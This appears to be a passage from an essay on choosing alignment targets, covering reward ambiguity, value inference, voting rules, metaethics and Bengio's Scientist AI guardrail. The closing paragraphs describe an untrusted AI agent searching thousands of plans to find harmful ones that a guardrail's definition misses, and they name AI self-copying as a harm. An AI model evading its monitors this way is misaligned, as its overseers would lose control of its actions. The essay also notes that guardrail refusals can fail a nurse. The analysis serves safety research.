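Skalse and colleagues show how to tell whether such an ambiguity matters. They group the reward functions that a source of data can't distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward function in a group leads to the same result. For example, a system that only has to pick the answer this person prefers will pick the honest one under either explanation.

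The strength of a preference matters when a system has to weigh one person against another. Suppose Ann picks the honest answer 73% of the time, Bob picks the kind one 73% of the time, and an assistant has to send them both the same message. If Ann values the honest answer 1 unit more than the kind one, and Bob values the kind answer 0.5 units more than the honest one, honesty gives the higher total. If Bob cares more and Ann chooses more consistently, kindness does. Their choices are the same in both cases. A similar problem can arise with one person who answers medical questions carefully and film questions carelessly, if the system assumes equal care on both.

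Skalse and colleagues also note that changing the reward for a step that can't occur in an environment doesn't affect behaviour there. People's choices therefore give no direct evidence of how they value outcomes that none of their actions could bring about. A powerful AI system might make some of those outcomes possible, and to estimate their value it would have to rely on its prior or ask people to imagine them.

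### Planners and rewards

People are inconsistent, but they also make systematic mistakes, such as planning too little time for a task. Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe these mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider the general problem of inferring someone's values from their behaviour when their rationality is unknown. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Behaviour is then evidence about the planner and the reward function together.

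"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given the right planner. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

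The likelihood of some behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners, so calculating it requires a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as the suggested priors for the Predictor do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough. Here are four explanations of someone who nearly always tells the truth:

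| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with human biases | Values honesty, among other things |
| The same planner, but aiming for the lowest reward | The exact opposite of those values |
| Ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything |
| Takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

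The explanation with opposite values is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs. If these take five extra bits, a prior that halves the weight for each bit favours the sensible explanation by 32 to 1, and no observation of behaviour will change those odds. That leaves about a 3% chance that the person wants the reverse of what they seem to want, which is far too high for a guardrail.

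The last two explanations are a greater problem because they may be simpler than the sensible one. They need little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If that took 30 extra bits, the prior would favour an empty explanation by about a billion to one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible, but only conjecture that the sensible one is not close to the simplest.

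Still, people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI system infer the rest.

The Predictor's data would include much writing about people's motives, so it might learn to attribute values the way people do. Its developers would still have to decide that this is the right standard, and people don't all attribute values the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which the order of questions changed people's judgments of their own values.

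The posterior over values is still exact when behaviour underdetermines them, because Bayes' rule gives one answer for a given prior over planners and reward functions. The important difference is that behaviour can't correct a bad prior about planners, whereas laboratory measurements could correct a bad prior about whether a compound is toxic. In this respect, a person's values are like harms that nobody reports at the clinic, except that nobody can send investigators to find the values.

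The Predictor would also face this problem whenever someone asked it about a person's intentions or wishes. The argument at the start of this section therefore makes the wrong distinction. It should separate questions that evidence can settle from those it can't, and a system trained toward a posterior will have to answer both kinds.

### Choosing a target by document or vote

Developers could also choose a target directly instead of inferring values. Bengio suggests something like this for the meaning of "harm". People might clarify in ordinary language what kind of harm they mean, perhaps through a democratic process or by using the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would then consider every plausible reading of that text, given everything else it has learned about human culture. Bengio prefers this to having people label examples of harm, because a network could too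 easily overfit the examples.

A vote gives a definite result, but only after someone has chosen a voting rule. Suppose 100 people rank three policies, A, B and C, for how an assistant should deliver bad medical news:

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| C, B, A | 35 |
| B, C, A | 25 |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the winner is A. If the policy with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes move to their second choice, C beats A by 60 to 40. If the winner has to beat each of the others in a direct comparison, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

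Any of these results would be easier to check a system against than P_n, because a policy is a short text that anyone can read. But a policy still needs interpretation in new cases, and the AI graders that applied OpenAI's specification often disagreed about what it required. The result of a vote also depends on the choice of voters, options and voting rule, much as P_n depends on the prior and how the data are labelled. More data reduce the influence of the prior on identifiable questions, but more ballots don't show which voting rule is right.

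### Whether there is a correct answer

A chosen target can be exact without being correct, and philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that could make it correct. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Derek Parfit argued that we have a reason to avoid future agony even if we don't care about it, and that this reason doesn't come from our desires or conventions. Richard Boyd thought of goodness as a natural property, like health, made up of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another. He thought people learn about it through experience and theory, as they do in science. For realists, a correct target exists, and votes and inferred preferences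 can miss it. Boyd's version also gives some hope that ordinary evidence bears on it.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. J. L. Mackie held that moral judgments claim an objective authority that nothing in the world has, so they are false, and that people have to invent morality rather than discover it. Simon Blackburn holds that calling cruelty wrong expresses an attitude towards it. He thinks we can still call the judgment true and criticise people who disagree, without any further fact to support us. Sharon Street holds that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values and the facts, so people with different values can have different correct answers. An AI system could try to estimate those answers, but it would first have to infer each person's values.

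On procedural views, an answer is right because of how people reached it. John Rawls illustrated this with gambling. If the bets are fair and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. Someone who holds a procedural view wouldn't regard a fair vote as a rough measurement of a deeper moral fact.

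But the procedure can be hard to specify. Rawls also described reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann count this among the still underdefined and disputed proposals for finding people's real values.

### Moral claims in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid taking sides on whether there is a moral truth. Contextualization would turn "torture is wrong" into a record that a certain person said so, and people with any view of morality can agree that such a record is true or false. Bengio and colleagues say the system isn't guaranteed to reach the moral truth, if there is one, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

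The Predictor could therefore estimate how many Canadians will call some policy unfair in 2030, which a poll could check. How it should treat unfairness itself is less clear. Since the design adds a latent variable for the truth of every asserted claim, contextualization has to determine whether "torture is wrong" asserts a claim. If it does, nobody can measure the variable for its truth, and the posterior will depend heavily on the prior and on what people say. If it is more like "Red is the best color", which Bengio and colleagues treat as expressing a preference, the system learns only about the speaker. Either way, the designers take a position on whether moral statements can be true or false, which philosophers dispute.

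The guardrail deals only with a particular harmful event, not with whether an action is wrong. Bengio and colleagues say people should choose the event because the choice is normative. Their examples include the system copying itself to an outside server and one actor gaining economic or political resources beyond a specified threshold.

Someone has to set that threshold and decide how much additional risk is acceptable. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe option. That could be a mistake if a nurse asks how to treat an overdose, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

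They concede that choosing a harmful event well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". But they say the choice doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the deployed guardrail and the safety analysis.

The reply is convincing about training. On queries about the chosen harm, training would reward the Predictor for matching P_n, not for preventing the harm. A poor definition of the harm therefore wouldn't give the Predictor a goal to pursue, whereas a poor reward model can.

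But Fornasiere and colleagues also want the system to guard AI agents that people don't fully trust, and such an agent may search for plans that the guardrail allows. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's possible plans would cause a serious harm that the definition leaves out, and that these plans also serve its goal best. If the agent proposes a plan at random, the chance that it is one of these harmful plans is 0.1%. If it compares 5,000 plans and proposes the best, the chance is over 99%. The guardrail would approve such a plan even if Q equalled P_n on every query. Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of agents built around the Predictor from their present argument.
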